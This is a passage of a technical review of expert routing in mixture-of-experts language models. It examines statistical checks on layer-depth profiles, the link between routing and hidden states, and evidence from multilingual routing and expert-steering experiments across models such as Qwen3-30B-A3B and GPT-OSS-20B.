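The entries also measure different things. A layer where expert profiles agree across datasets may not be the layer that most affects the output, and training may change a third layer most. Qwen3-30B-A3B is the closest comparison because it appears under three functions, but each of those studies used its own method and the versions of the model differ. The order of the functions by depth is therefore only suggestive.

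Studies of other behaviours and meanings widen the range of depths but don't settle the order in which they appear. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) finds that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, builds up in mid-to-late layers. For subject matter, *DBES* (2026), a benchmark of expert specialisation, reports almost no specialisation in the first layers and a sharp rise in the last layers of models trained for long reasoning. In Qwen3-235B, however, it finds that medical text uses largely separate experts from the first layer. Refusal may have no single location, since *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) concludes that a model's components contribute unevenly to refusal and that the signals in its routing differ from those in its experts' outputs.

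### Which of these functions are behavioural traits?

Whether the late peak for facts counts against the proposal depends on what the proposal covers. Fayyaz and colleagues write about "high-level behavioral traits" but do not define the term. They criticise the work on thinking markers for targeting reasoning effort instead of "broader traits like factuality or toxicity", which suggests reasoning is outside the claim. But they also say experts encode "behavioral and skill-specific functions", which would easily include reasoning.

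A trait can sensibly be defined as a way of responding that could vary while the request and the model's knowledge stay the same. For example, a model can refuse or comply, rely on a document or its memory, write for a beginner or a specialist, and check its answer once or five times. Knowing that a road is in Virginia and telling apart two meanings of "carry" are abilities rather than traits, because a model may need them however it behaves. The word-meaning results are still relevant, because a router that responds to intent must have access to more than the word itself.

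Reasoning steps are a borderline case. A label such as "planning" describes what one sentence does, and half of the labelled segments are no longer than 16 tokens. How often a model re-checks its answer is more like a trait, and suppressing planning experts changed it. But that result isn't tied to a particular depth, and the layer 12 finding is about the labels.

Under this narrow definition, the late peak for facts doesn't contradict the proposal, but little evidence is left to support it. Counts of expert use show a cluster in the middle layers for safety and faithfulness, but the study of user preferences covered only those layers, and sycophancy extends beyond them. If every function more abstract than vocabulary counts as a trait, there is more evidence, but some of it contradicts the proposal.

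It is hard to rule out a role for the middle layers in recalling facts, because the expert counts that show a middle-layer cluster for faithfulness include experts linked to answering from memory. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, restoring the expert output helped recall most at layer 44. Both results could hold if the middle layers help determine which source the model relies on and later layers supply the word, but neither study tested this.

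## Checking that a depth pattern is real

A plot of risk differences by layer always has a highest point, and a ranking of experts always has a top 20%, even if the behaviour has no effect on routing. A researcher therefore has to estimate how much of a depth profile would appear by chance. Even a profile that chance doesn't explain could come from something other than the experts' own roles.

### Chance differences among 6,144 experts

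In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average expert runs on 6.25% of tokens. With 10,000 tokens in each set of texts, the standard error of a risk difference is

√(2 × 0.0625 × 0.9375 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0034

For a single expert, chance produces a difference above two standard errors, about 0.007, about one time in twenty. Among the model's 6,144 experts, about 280 would exceed that threshold by chance, and the largest chance difference would be about 0.013. Differences are noisier for heavily used experts, with a standard error of 0.0071 for an expert that runs on half of all tokens.

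This calculation treats every token as an independent observation, but tokens from the same text tend to use the same experts. If each text has m tokens and the correlation between two of its tokens is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With texts of 100 tokens and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.4, and the largest difference expected by chance rises to about 0.03. Real routing is clearly correlated. In Qwen3-235B, *DBES* found that at least one expert stayed active for five tokens in a row about 3% of the time, 32 times the random baseline.

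Noise can also vary with depth. In Mixtral, for example, consecutive tokens shared a first-choice expert much more often at layer 15 than at layer 0. The same number of tokens would therefore give noisier risk differences at layer 15, and a ranking that didn't correct for this could pick more experts from the middle layers because of noise alone.

The largest differences that Fayyaz and colleagues plotted for GPT-OSS-20B, about 0.2 for faithfulness and up to 0.6 for refusals, are far too big to be noise. But even when the experts' differences are real, the way those experts are spread across layers can be due to chance. Suppose every expert, whatever its layer, has a 20% chance of being in the top group. A layer of 128 experts would then have 25.6 top-group experts on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and the fullest of 48 layers would have about 36. The table compares such chance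 peaks with the highest axis marks on the plots by Fayyaz and colleagues, which roughly indicate the observed peaks.

| Model | Fullest layer expected by chance | Highest axis mark, faithfulness | Highest axis mark, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36 | 40 | 30 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| OLMoE | 19 | 15 | 20 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 5 | 4 |

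In every model except OLMoE, the faithfulness peaks are higher than chance would produce. The safety peaks are only about as high as an even spread across layers would produce, so their height is not evidence of clustering. Their position could be, because chance peaks would fall anywhere rather than repeatedly in the middle. A better statistic is the share of top-group experts in the middle third of the layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, chance would rarely move that share more than three percentage points from a third, so even modest clustering would be detectable.

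### Shuffled labels and new data

Shuffling the labels measures the noise without a formula. For paired texts, a researcher picks pairs at random, swaps the labels within them, recalculates every expert's risk difference and records the largest. After a thousand repeats, a difference measured with the true labels counts as significant if it exceeds the largest one in at least 95% of the shuffles. The researcher has to swap the labels of whole texts, because shuffling individual tokens would ignore the correlation between tokens in the same text and make the threshold too low. The same shuffles show how many experts from each layer would reach the top group by chance.

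Selection needs a separate check because the best of many noisy candidates, whether experts or layers, usually looks better than it is. *Ban&Pick* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the three most used experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and forced the model to use each one in turn. The best three raised accuracy on Winogrande, a common-sense test, by 1.3 to 1.8 points each and by 2.7 points together. They were in layers 1, 10 and 25, so the search does not single out the middle layers. But it scored nearly 80 candidates on the same benchmark used to report the gains. Choosing experts on half of the questions and testing them on the other half would remove this selection bias.

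Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, applied several checks of this kind to models that read images. A question such as "What color is the dog?" can lead a model to invent an answer when the picture has no dog. They trained a linear classifier to detect when the object was missing from the router probabilities for the word "dog", using all 6,144 experts of a Qwen3 vision model. On new images from the same dataset, the classifier scored a picture without the object higher than a picture with it 99.9% of the time.

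With shuffled labels, a classifier for a second model, Gemma, scored 51.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Each question came with one picture that had the object and one that didn't, so the question's wording could not reveal the answer. A classifier that used only the input embeddings scored exactly 50%. On a different dataset, the Qwen classifier's score fell to 81%. Part of the original signal was therefore specific to the first dataset, perhaps because its pictures without the object were all edited.

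Guo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the last layer's hidden state, ignoring the routing, and it scored 99.8%. Routing made the information easy to trace to particular experts, but the hidden state also contained almost all of it.

Shuffling the labels or testing on new texts of the same kind cannot rule out a confound such as the difference in wording between refusals and harmful answers. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the wording as well as to the behaviour, and new refusals still contain words like "sorry".

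### Does the pattern belong to the experts?

The near-tie between routing and hidden states is what Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick would expect. They argue that expert choice mainly reflects how a model arranges its hidden states, because the router is a linear map. If W is the router's matrix and hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for two tokens, they prove that

‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + remainder

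The left side is the distance between the two tokens' router scores. Π keeps only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and ‖WΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a difference in those directions. The remainder covers the other directions and is usually small. So two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. In the toy layer from the first section, moving the token's vector from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) changes no expert's score by more than 0.1, and the same two experts still run.

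Tokens that use similar experts don't necessarily have similar hidden states. GPT-OSS-20B's router turns 2,880 numbers into 32 scores, so at least 2,848 independent directions have no effect on the scores. Two tokens can differ greatly along these directions and still go to the same experts. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the theorem's bound supports only "sufficient".

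Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of tokens in 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but some tokens with dissimilar hidden states did too. They found much the same for whole passages of web text and mathematics. Tokens with similar scores can still go to different experts, because a tiny difference in scores can change which experts make the top k. When they kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

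A cluster in the middle layers could therefore be real and still be weak evidence about the experts. If the hidden states of refusals and compliant answers differ most at mid-depth, almost any router there will send them to different experts, even if those experts do nothing special about refusal. Dense models would have the same profile in their hidden states. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that the middle layers of dense models had richer representations than the last ones, so this explanation is plausible for many behaviours.

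To check it, a researcher can train the same classifier on the hidden states of each layer and compare its profile with the routing profile. If the two rise and fall together, the routing shows where the information is available, but not which component uses it. The experts may still matter, because the argument is about which experts run, not what they compute, and earlier experts help produce the hidden states that later routers read. Only an intervention on the experts can show whether they contribute to the behaviour.

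Training can also change how closely routing follows the hidden states at each depth. In GPT-OSS-20B, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike in later layers because they share a strong common direction. If the router didn't compensate, this would push more and more tokens towards the same experts. Wang and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified load-balancing loss, that the optimal router ignores the common direction. GPT-OSS-20B's router partly does this. After layer 11, the hidden states keep becoming more alike, but the router's scores do not.

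They didn't see this in Trinity Mini or Moonlight, two models whose developers balanced the load without such a loss. Both developers also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss. Still, two models with the same division of labour could have different routing profiles because of differences in training.

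### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

The last layers can look uninformative because of which tokens a study counts. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a difficult exam question and a long passage about the history of Wimbledon. While the model read them, its later layers used nearly the same set of experts for both. Once it began to answer the exam question, the two patterns of expert use diverged.

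They then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing the ones the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. This raised prediction loss by less than 10% on prompts from four subjects, but substantially on texts that included an answer, so the removed experts mattered mostly for writing answers.

Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS's fixed answer format is responsible. Its replies begin with the same special markers and a phrase such as "We need to", so the last layers may already be preparing the same opening while the model reads any prompt. The effect weakened when they removed the chat formatting, and it was absent in ERNIE-4.5, a model without reasoning training.

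For the faithfulness profile, Fayyaz and colleagues counted only the question tokens, which the model reads before it writes anything. If GPT-OSS-20B's last layers use the same experts for every prompt, those experts' risk differences will be close to zero even if they later help to write an answer that follows the document. This could explain some of the contrast between the model's middle and last layers. Counting the tokens of the model's own answers would be a useful check, although answers with and without the document would differ in wording.

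Who wrote a text also affects its routing. Wang and colleagues ran solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. The gap between these overlaps and the overlap among one model's repeated attempts at the same problem was similar in every layer. Stock refusals and harmful answers taken from a dataset have different authors, so a study comparing them should take both from the same source where possible.

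### Experts that run for every subject

Alternatively, most routing may have little to do with a text's subject or behaviour. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains, such as law, physics and the humanities. At each layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found the k experts with the highest average router weight in each domain, where k is the number of experts the model picks per token. The overlap between domains, measured by the Jaccard index, averaged 0.87 in all three models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where k is eight, two domains typically share seven or eight of these experts.

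A "Standing Committee" is the group of experts that rank high most consistently across domains. To qualify, an expert must be in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, and no other candidate that meets this threshold can beat it on both average rank and stability of rank. The resulting committees have one to five members and receive up to 70.5% of a layer's router weight.

The paper describes these committees as clearest in the middle layers, but averages of its layer-by-layer figures over each third of the model show this pattern less consistently.

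| Model | Committee's share of router weight, early layers | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42% | 43% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34% | 40% | 34% |

Only Qwen3-30B-A3B has a peak in the middle, and OLMoE has a dip there. The shares also depend on the selection rule. If one expert in a layer has both the best and the most stable rank, the committee has only one member, even if all the domains share many other experts.

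A bigger concern is that Wang, Xu and colleagues by default read the routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in much the same way whatever the subject, so a router that followed vocabulary would send those last tokens to the same experts, and so would a late layer that was preparing to answer with a letter. Their test on web text in ten languages avoids the exam format. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, but in six of the 14 layers they list, the web committee shared no members with the exam committee. Overall, 8 of the 28 web committee members were also in the exam committee for the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. Some experts evidently serve very different texts, but many are on the committee for only one of the two datasets.

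The committees seem to matter. Blocking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut correct answers from 39% to 12% at layer 2, to 9% at layer 10 and to 3% at layer 26. In more than a third of cases, the model gave no answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically block random or equally busy experts for comparison, so part of the drop could come from losing heavily used experts, whether or not they belong to a committee.

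*Ban&Pick* describes the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, very differently. Chen and colleagues counted all prompt and answer tokens on tasks in mathematics, code and general science. In most layers, the most-used experts changed with the task. Expert 95 in layer 16 was used heavily only in mathematics, and expert 91 in layer 29 processed 66.9% of tokens in code but was rarely used in the other tasks. A few experts, such as expert 48 in layer 4, were used heavily in all three.

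The two results are compatible if the last token of an exam prompt is unusually uniform. Counts over all tokens are a better guide for steering, because an intervention normally applies to every token. These counts are consistent with experts having particular roles, though some of those roles seem close to specialising in vocabulary. For example, the tokens most often routed to the mathematics expert were digits, operators and mathematical terms.

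An expert that runs equally often in both sets of texts has a risk difference near zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. This is always true of shared experts, because they run on every token. A depth profile for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two shared experts, therefore omits whatever they contribute at each layer.

Frequent use is also a poor measure of influence. Chen and colleagues removed the most frequently used mathematics experts one at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed on 1,000 problems. Most removals made almost no difference, but three had a much larger effect, especially the removal of expert 18 in layer 9. When they forced the model to use that expert, the model solved 5 of 24 problems it had previously got wrong.

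They then reduced the number of experts per token from eight to three, one layer at a time. This changed the output most near the beginning or end of the model and hardly at all in many middle layers, so the ends look most important by this measure. The small training experiment in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* gave nearly the opposite order, with experts mattering least at the two ends. A model trained without experts can adapt to their absence, whereas a finished model already depends on the ones it has. Neither result shows which layers control a behaviour.

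### Profiles that differ between models

A pattern that appears in one model may come from that model's training. *DBES* compares five models on nine sets of questions. For each set, it scores how unevenly a model uses the experts in a layer, where 0 means perfectly even use. The table gives the scores for the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer, in that order.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Medicine |
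|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct | 0.27, 0.68, 0.41 | 0.33, 0.96, 0.67 | 0.45, 0.85, 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Thinking | 0.19, 0.76, 0.31 | 0.36, 0.98, 0.81 | 0.96, 0.85, 1.90 |
| Qwen3-235B, Thinking | 0.30, 0.55, 0.33 | 0.31, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.57, 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06, 0.22, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.28, 0.35 | 0.06, 0.31, 0.68 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09, 0.43, 0.37 | 0.11, 0.58, 0.45 | 0.15, 0.49, 0.72 |

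The Instruct version of Qwen3-30B-A3B has a low-high-low profile in all nine sets, as one would expect if subject matter had most influence on routing in the middle. In these three layers, the late surge that *DBES* reports for the Thinking (long-reasoning) versions appears almost only in the medical sets. In Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking, the last layer scores clearly higher than the middle one only for the two medical sets, which are two parts of the same exam. Code scores about the same in both layers, and the other subjects score lower in the last layer.

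The results for DeepSeek-R1 don't fit the description either. *DBES* groups this reasoning model with the standard models whose specialisation declines at the end. But its score rises from the middle layer to the last in seven of the nine sets. A plot of all the layers could still show a peak between these points.

An uneven score also doesn't prove that a subject has its own experts, because every subject could favour the same ones. *DBES* therefore also compares the subjects with each other. In Qwen3-235B, most subjects use similar experts in the first layer, different ones in the middle and similar ones again at the end. In DeepSeek-R1, the subjects use very similar experts at first and increasingly different ones up to the last layer. Studying only one of these models would therefore give the wrong idea of where to find subject-specific experts in the other.

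Training small models from scratch gives more control over such comparisons. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, used Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so that most tokens can be identified by language. They measured the share of each expert's tokens that comes from its most common language, excluding tokens such as digits that occur in all eight. This share ranges from 12.5% for an expert that receives the languages equally to 100% for one that receives a single language.

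They trained eight-layer models that alternate between dense layers and layers with experts. Under every load-balancing setting they tried, specialisation was low in the first layer with experts. In the last one, it was higher than in any of their single-layer models. Specialisation thus rose with depth, as Muennighoff and colleagues found for vocabulary in OLMoE, and the middle didn't stand out. The low score in the first layer doesn't rule out routing by token, because an expert could reliably receive one set of Korean tokens and another set of Hindi ones and still score low.

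Falke and colleagues confirmed in their single-layer models the *Demons in the Detail* finding that experts specialise more when training balances the load over more text at once. The amount of text mattered more than the choice of balancing method. They suggest that different layers may need different settings, since the first layer with experts was the hardest to balance. Until developers test that, a low score in the early layers of any model could partly reflect a balancing rule poorly suited to those layers.

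## Testing interventions layer by layer: the evidence from languages

To learn which layers to act on, researchers have to make the same kind of change at several depths and compare the results. Work on languages comes closest to such a test. A sentence and its translation have the same meaning but share few tokens. If routing near the ends of a model depends on vocabulary, routers there should send the two versions to different experts. Where routing depends on meaning, both versions should go to mostly the same experts.

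However, translation changes the script, word order and number of tokens as well as the vocabulary, while names, digits and punctuation may stay the same. A router could also respond to the language as a whole rather than to individual words.

### Measuring routing divergence

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared English with 12 other languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, Phi-3.5-MoE and OLMoE. The text came from FLORES-200, a dataset with the same passages in many languages.

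The tokens of two translations don't line up one to one, so the researchers averaged the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a passage. This gives a profile q for each layer, with one number per expert. They chose averaging over counting the selected experts because the counts were noisier. But with averaging, an expert that often narrowly misses selection still adds to the profile, although it contributes nothing to the output when it isn't selected.

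They then compared each profile with the one for the English version using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Herbst and colleagues also used to score OLMoE's experts. It can be written in terms of entropy, which is highest when all experts have equal probability and zero when one expert has all of it:

H(q) = −Σ qᵢ · log₂ qᵢ

D = H(q̄) − ½ (H(q₁) + H(q₂)), where q̄ is the average of q₁ and q₂

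Raw values of D are hard to compare across layers because router entropy falls with depth. Two nearly even profiles can't differ much, but two concentrated ones can. With N experts, H(q̄) is at most log₂ N, which also limits D. Bandarkar and colleagues divide D by that limit:

routing divergence = D / (log₂ N − ½ (H(q₁) + H(q₂)))

Here is an example with four experts.

| Layer | English profile | French profile | D | Routing divergence |
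|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| Late | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.139 | 0.50 |

In both layers, the two languages share one of their top two experts and differ on the other. D is nearly ten times higher in the late layer only because routing is more concentrated there, and normalisation removes the difference.

The correction also gives small differences more weight in high-entropy layers, which are mostly the early ones. High divergence in early layers is therefore more convincing if it also appears with other measures.

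### The U-shape and its exceptions

Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing divergence from English was high in the first and last layers and much lower in between. This U-shape is clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it appears for every language. GPT-OSS-20B also has a clear U-shape, and is the only one of the four models with higher divergence at the start than at the end.

Phi-3.5-MoE fits the pattern only if its first two layers, where divergence is very low, are excluded. Its first layer sends every language to the same few experts. The researchers couldn't explain this, but suggest that the layer's load may be poorly balanced. A router that sorted tokens by vocabulary would be unlikely to treat Bengali and English alike, so this layer probably doesn't sort them that way. In OLMoE, which was trained on English, most of the languages show no U-shape, although French and Chinese, which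 it handles somewhat better, do.

Other measures confirm the late rise in divergence more firmly than they do the high values in the early layers. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the sets of most-used experts without correcting for entropy. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap with English in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Lower values mean more language-specific routing.

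| Language | Early layers | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Overlap falls sharply in the late layers for every language. In the early layers, it is clearly lower than in the middle layers for Bengali, Swahili and Thai, almost the same for Russian, and the same for Japanese.

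Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, found a similar asymmetry when they compared Hebrew with English. They measured the cosine similarity between the two languages' expert use at each layer. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the similarity was lower in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model with experts in 23 of its 52 layers, they report a drop only in the late layers. Late layers therefore seem to use different experts for different languages in most models, while early layers do so in some.

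### Late experts for a language rather than a word

Bandarkar and colleagues also measured router entropy for single tokens, which is low when the router gives most of its weight to a few experts. Entropy fell with depth in every language, but it fell faster in languages other than English, often with a further large drop in the last layer. They suggest that the final layers have only a few experts for producing non-English text and many more for English.

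A second measurement, the number of experts shared by two tokens from the same passage, supports this. Across 500 random pairs per passage, tokens in non-English passages shared far more experts in the last layers than tokens in English ones.

This complicates the idea that late layers specialise in vocabulary. Two random words from a Swahili passage often go to the same experts in a late layer, whereas they would usually go to different ones if the router followed individual words. The router therefore seems to be responding to the language. In English, where tokens spread over more experts, late routing could still follow the next word, as Muennighoff and colleagues found in OLMoE.

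Bar Joseph and colleagues found the same narrowing with a different kind of entropy, calculated from each expert's share of all the tokens in a layer. With 128 experts, the maximum is 7 bits. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, most layers scored between 5.0 and 5.5 bits, equivalent to spreading the tokens evenly over 32 to 45 experts. In the final layers, the score dropped sharply for Hebrew and Japanese but much less for English. The paper attributes the sharp drops to the small amount of Hebrew and Japanese text in the model's training data.

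Further training can change this part of the depth profile. After training on a mixture of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, Qwen3-30B-A3B spread Hebrew over more experts in nearly every layer, although a smaller late drop remained. In Nemotron, the drop largely disappeared, and the average similarity between Hebrew and English routing rose from 0.82 to 0.96. Average scores on Hebrew tests rose by about one point for Qwen and 2.4 points for Nemotron. These gains are weak evidence about where to intervene, because the new data could have improved the scores without the change in routing.

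### Language ability and subject matter

In the middle layers, the languages a model performs best in are also the ones it routes most like English. Bandarkar and colleagues compared routing divergence from English with accuracy on Belebele, a reading test based on the FLORES passages. In OLMoE, the correlation was between −0.95 and −0.80 throughout the middle layers. Routing for Bambara, in which the models perform very poorly, diverged strongly from English at every depth.

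The relationship was weakest in GPT-OSS-20B, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.60. With only 12 languages, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so most of this range could be due to chance. Models also route related languages similarly, even in the middle layers, and languages close to English may be easier for a model trained mostly on English. The researchers found similar but slightly weaker patterns with Chinese or French as the reference, and concluded that relatedness explains only a small part of the trend.

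Changing the subject instead of the language produced the opposite pattern across layers. Routing for English texts on mathematics and medicine differed from routing for general English text most in the middle layers and less at the two ends. These differences were smaller than those between languages.

This is some of the better evidence for a division by depth, because the same models and measure give opposite profiles for language and subject. But it doesn't fit a simple vocabulary account. Mathematical and medical texts use many words that are rare elsewhere, so if routers in the first and last layers followed individual words, they should separate these subjects too. Perhaps vocabulary differs much less between subjects than between languages, or perhaps these layers respond more to language than to particular words.

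### Steering towards the experts English uses

The correlation suggested that if a model solves a problem in English with certain middle-layer experts but uses them less in Swahili, making it use them more in Swahili might help it solve the problem in that language.

Bandarkar and colleagues found these experts by subtracting each expert's rate of use on general English text from its rate on English mathematics or medical text. This resembles a risk difference, except that the texts are not paired. They called an expert a task expert if the difference exceeded a threshold, such as 0.3. They identified "multilingual" experts in the same way, by comparing other languages with English.

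At thresholds of 0.3 or more, no expert in any of the four models was in both groups. With so few experts in each group, this is less striking evidence that language and task skills are separate than the paper suggests. In GPT-OSS-20B, 9 of the 768 experts passed the threshold for mathematics and 63 passed it for other languages. Two random groups of those sizes would share no expert about 46% of the time.

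The researchers tried two strengths of steering. The hard version moves an expert's score just above the highest in the layer, as SteerMoE does. The soft version adds a multiple λ of the standard deviation s of the layer's scores:

z′ = z + λ · s

In the toy layer from the first section, with scores of 0.5, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0, s is about 1.08. With λ = 0.5, boosting expert 1 raises its score from 0.5 to 1.04, just above expert 4's 1.0, so expert 1 is selected instead. An expert further behind would still not be selected. Values of λ up to 1 worked best, and 0.5 was usually the most successful.

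They chose the layers in the low part of each U-shaped divergence curve. The table shows average accuracy in languages other than English. The mathematics test, MGSM, has 250 questions per language, and the medical test has 420.

| Model | Layers steered | Relative depth | Mathematics: experts and method | Accuracy | Medicine: experts and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 17–73% | 22, soft | 76.4% → 78.0% | 23, hard | 68.2% → 69.1% |
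| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 25–53% | 12, soft | 57.5% → 58.9% | 2, soft | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4–19 of 24 | 17–79% | 9, hard | 68.9% → 71.5% | 6, soft | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The gains are small, mostly one to two percentage points, but consistent across three models and more than 15 languages. Accuracy rose in 54 of the 72 combinations of model, test and language, stayed the same in 6 and fell in 12. The largest gain was for Swahili mathematics in GPT-OSS-20B, from 52.4% to 62.0%, and the largest loss was for Thai mathematics in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 84.8% to 80.4%. Accuracy in English, which already uses these experts, fell slightly in four of six cases.

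Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the threshold and the strength for each model. If they used the test questions to do so, the gains are somewhat inflated. *RA-MoE* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on three kinds of task in six languages, and found much smaller gains. Average accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. These models are older and weaker, so they may have had less English skill to transfer, or the settings may have suited them less well.

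### What happened outside the middle layers

The failed interventions matter as much as the successful ones for the question of placement. Bandarkar and colleagues first found that they could deactivate many multilingual experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, without much harm. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead deactivated multilingual experts in the early and late layers or task experts in the middle. No form of deactivation improved accuracy.

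Boosting task experts instead produced a gain in the chosen layers but a loss when the range extended slightly beyond them. Activating multilingual experts at the ends of the model as well mostly cancelled the benefit. The paper reports that results depended far more on the choice of layers than on the threshold or strength, but gives no figures for any of these comparisons. It counts nine mathematics experts in the whole of GPT-OSS-20B and nine in the steered layers, so restricting the layers seems to have excluded none.

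Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, do provide figures, for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their steering method looks for experts that both English and Chinese use often. For each one, they calculate W, the share of its use that comes from the source language (here, either English or Chinese), and keep experts for which neither language's share exceeds 70%. They then raise the expert's score:

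z′ = z + λ · W · |z|

The best λ was about 0.022, and accuracy fell steeply above about 0.026. An expert that English and Chinese use equally has a W of 0.5, so at the best λ its score rises by only about 1% of its size. A change this small affects which experts run only when scores are nearly tied.

The researchers steered layers 10–39 of 48 and, in separate tests, the early and late layers. The table gives accuracy on PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics test. The middle-layer column shows results with English as the source.

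| Language | No steering | Early layers steered | Middle layers steered | Late layers steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 85.6% | 85.6% | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| Swahili | 52.8% | 49.6% | 60.0% | 47.2% |
| French | 86.4% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| Spanish | 92.8% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 92.8% |
| Japanese | 82.4% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| German | 84.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Average | 80.8% | 79.6% | 82.7% | 79.7% |

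Steering the middle layers raised the average by 1.9 points, while steering the early layers lowered it by 1.2 and steering the late layers lowered it by 1.1. With Chinese as the source, steering the middle layers raised the average by 0.7. This is the most direct comparison of layer placement in the expert-steering literature covered so far.

Much of the difference comes from Swahili. Without it, the average changes are +0.8 for the middle layers, −0.8 for the early layers and −0.2 for the late ones. Chen and colleagues also report results for the best λ, which they found on the same benchmark, and don't say whether they searched separately for the best value at the ends. The comparison is also uneven, since the middle range covers 30 layers and the two ends together cover only 18.

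### Removing a language's own experts

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues blocked experts that mainly serve one language. An expert counts as exclusive to a language if it is among the 15 most used in its layer for that language and if its rate of use for that language is more than 40% of the sum of its rates over ten languages. For example, an expert that runs on 30% of Swahili tokens and 3% of tokens in each of the nine other languages has a Swahili share of 30/57, or 53%, which is above the 40% threshold.

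Language-specific experts are most common in early and late layers. For each language, the researchers blocked its experts in one group of five layers at a time and tested the model in that language. Language consistency measures how reliably the model writes in the intended language.

| Layers with blocked experts | MGSM accuracy, eight languages | MGSM accuracy, Bengali and Swahili | Language consistency, MGSM | Language consistency, translation |
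|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| 0–4 | 73.1% | 30.2% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| 22–26 | 83.6% | 66.0% | 90.6% | 97.1% |
| 43–47 | 78.4% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 60.9% |

Without the early experts, the model still answered in the right language but often misread the question, and its accuracy in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Without the late experts, it often solved the problem but switched to another language. In French, language consistency fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%.

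At least in this model, therefore, early experts help process text in a language and late experts help generate text in it. This fits separate roles for input and output vocabulary better than a single "vocabulary" role for both ends. Blocking another language's experts usually had little effect, so the damage didn't come simply from removing experts. The exceptions were among the weaker languages. For example, blocking Bengali's early experts reduced accuracy in Swahili from 54.8% to 34.4%.

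The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Few experts there are exclusive to one language, so the researchers blocked fewer of them. The result shows that the middle layers have little language-specific processing to remove, but not that they matter less or that other changes to them would be harmless. Blocking the same number of experts in each group of layers would help show whether the effect was small because fewer experts were blocked or because the middle layers matter less.

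### Training instead of steering

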